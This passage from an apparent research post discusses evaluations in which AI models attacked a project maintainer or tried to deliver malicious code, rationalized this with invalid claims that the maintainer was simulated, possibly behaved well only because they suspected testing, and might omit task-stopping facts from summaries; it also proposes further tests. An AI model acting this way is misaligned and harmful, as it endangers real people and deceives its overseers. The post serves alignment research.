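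Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm, and only Opus 5.5 never did. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also became more likely to state this conclusion when asked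 as it continued the task.

The other explanation is that training against harmful behavior generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This resembles drives that take turns, with concern about harm active during the questions and a drive to finish active during the tasks. But a single drive to complete whatever task the model is given could also explain both results, since the model would answer correctly when asked about harm and attack when asked to retrieve data.

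The invalid arguments are the best hint of a conflict, since a model with no concern about harm would have no obvious need to explain it away. But depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that training may favor reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports it. A model could learn this habit without having a competing drive to overcome.

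The institute's larger evaluation, with 100 simulated scenarios, is also hard to interpret as a conflict. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried in 1% of runs or fewer, and mostly cited harm or the limits of the task as reasons for not doing so. But these newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Their restraint may reflect a stronger concern about harm, or a single aim of doing well on the test.

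### Tests still to be done

Several rows of the table remain untested in these studies. Researchers could ask a model to choose between a blunt reply and a comforting one, then add a third reply that it never picks and see whether the choice changes. They could also offer a coin flip between the two replies. To test for vetoes, they could give a model one of two outcomes that serve different values, offer increasingly generous trades for the other, then repeat the test starting with the other outcome.

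The summaries in the institute's experiments suggest a way to test whether a model avoids triggering a rival drive. The original summaries misleadingly called real people "personas", which Järviniemi and colleagues corrected before their experiments. That wording may only have repeated an earlier mistake. Researchers could give a model facts that would make it stop the task if it read them later, and check whether its summary omits them more often than equally relevant facts that wouldn't affect the task. Selective omission would be like hiding the Oreo, although a single drive to finish the task could also cause it.

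To test more directly why Mythos 5 produces the invalid arguments, researchers could look for the internal activity it uses to recognize harm to real people, then weaken that activity while the model works. If the arguments are a response to an active concern about harm, they should become rarer while the attack continues. If they are only a habit of reasoning toward a finished task, they should remain about as common, provided the model can still tell real people from simulated ones.
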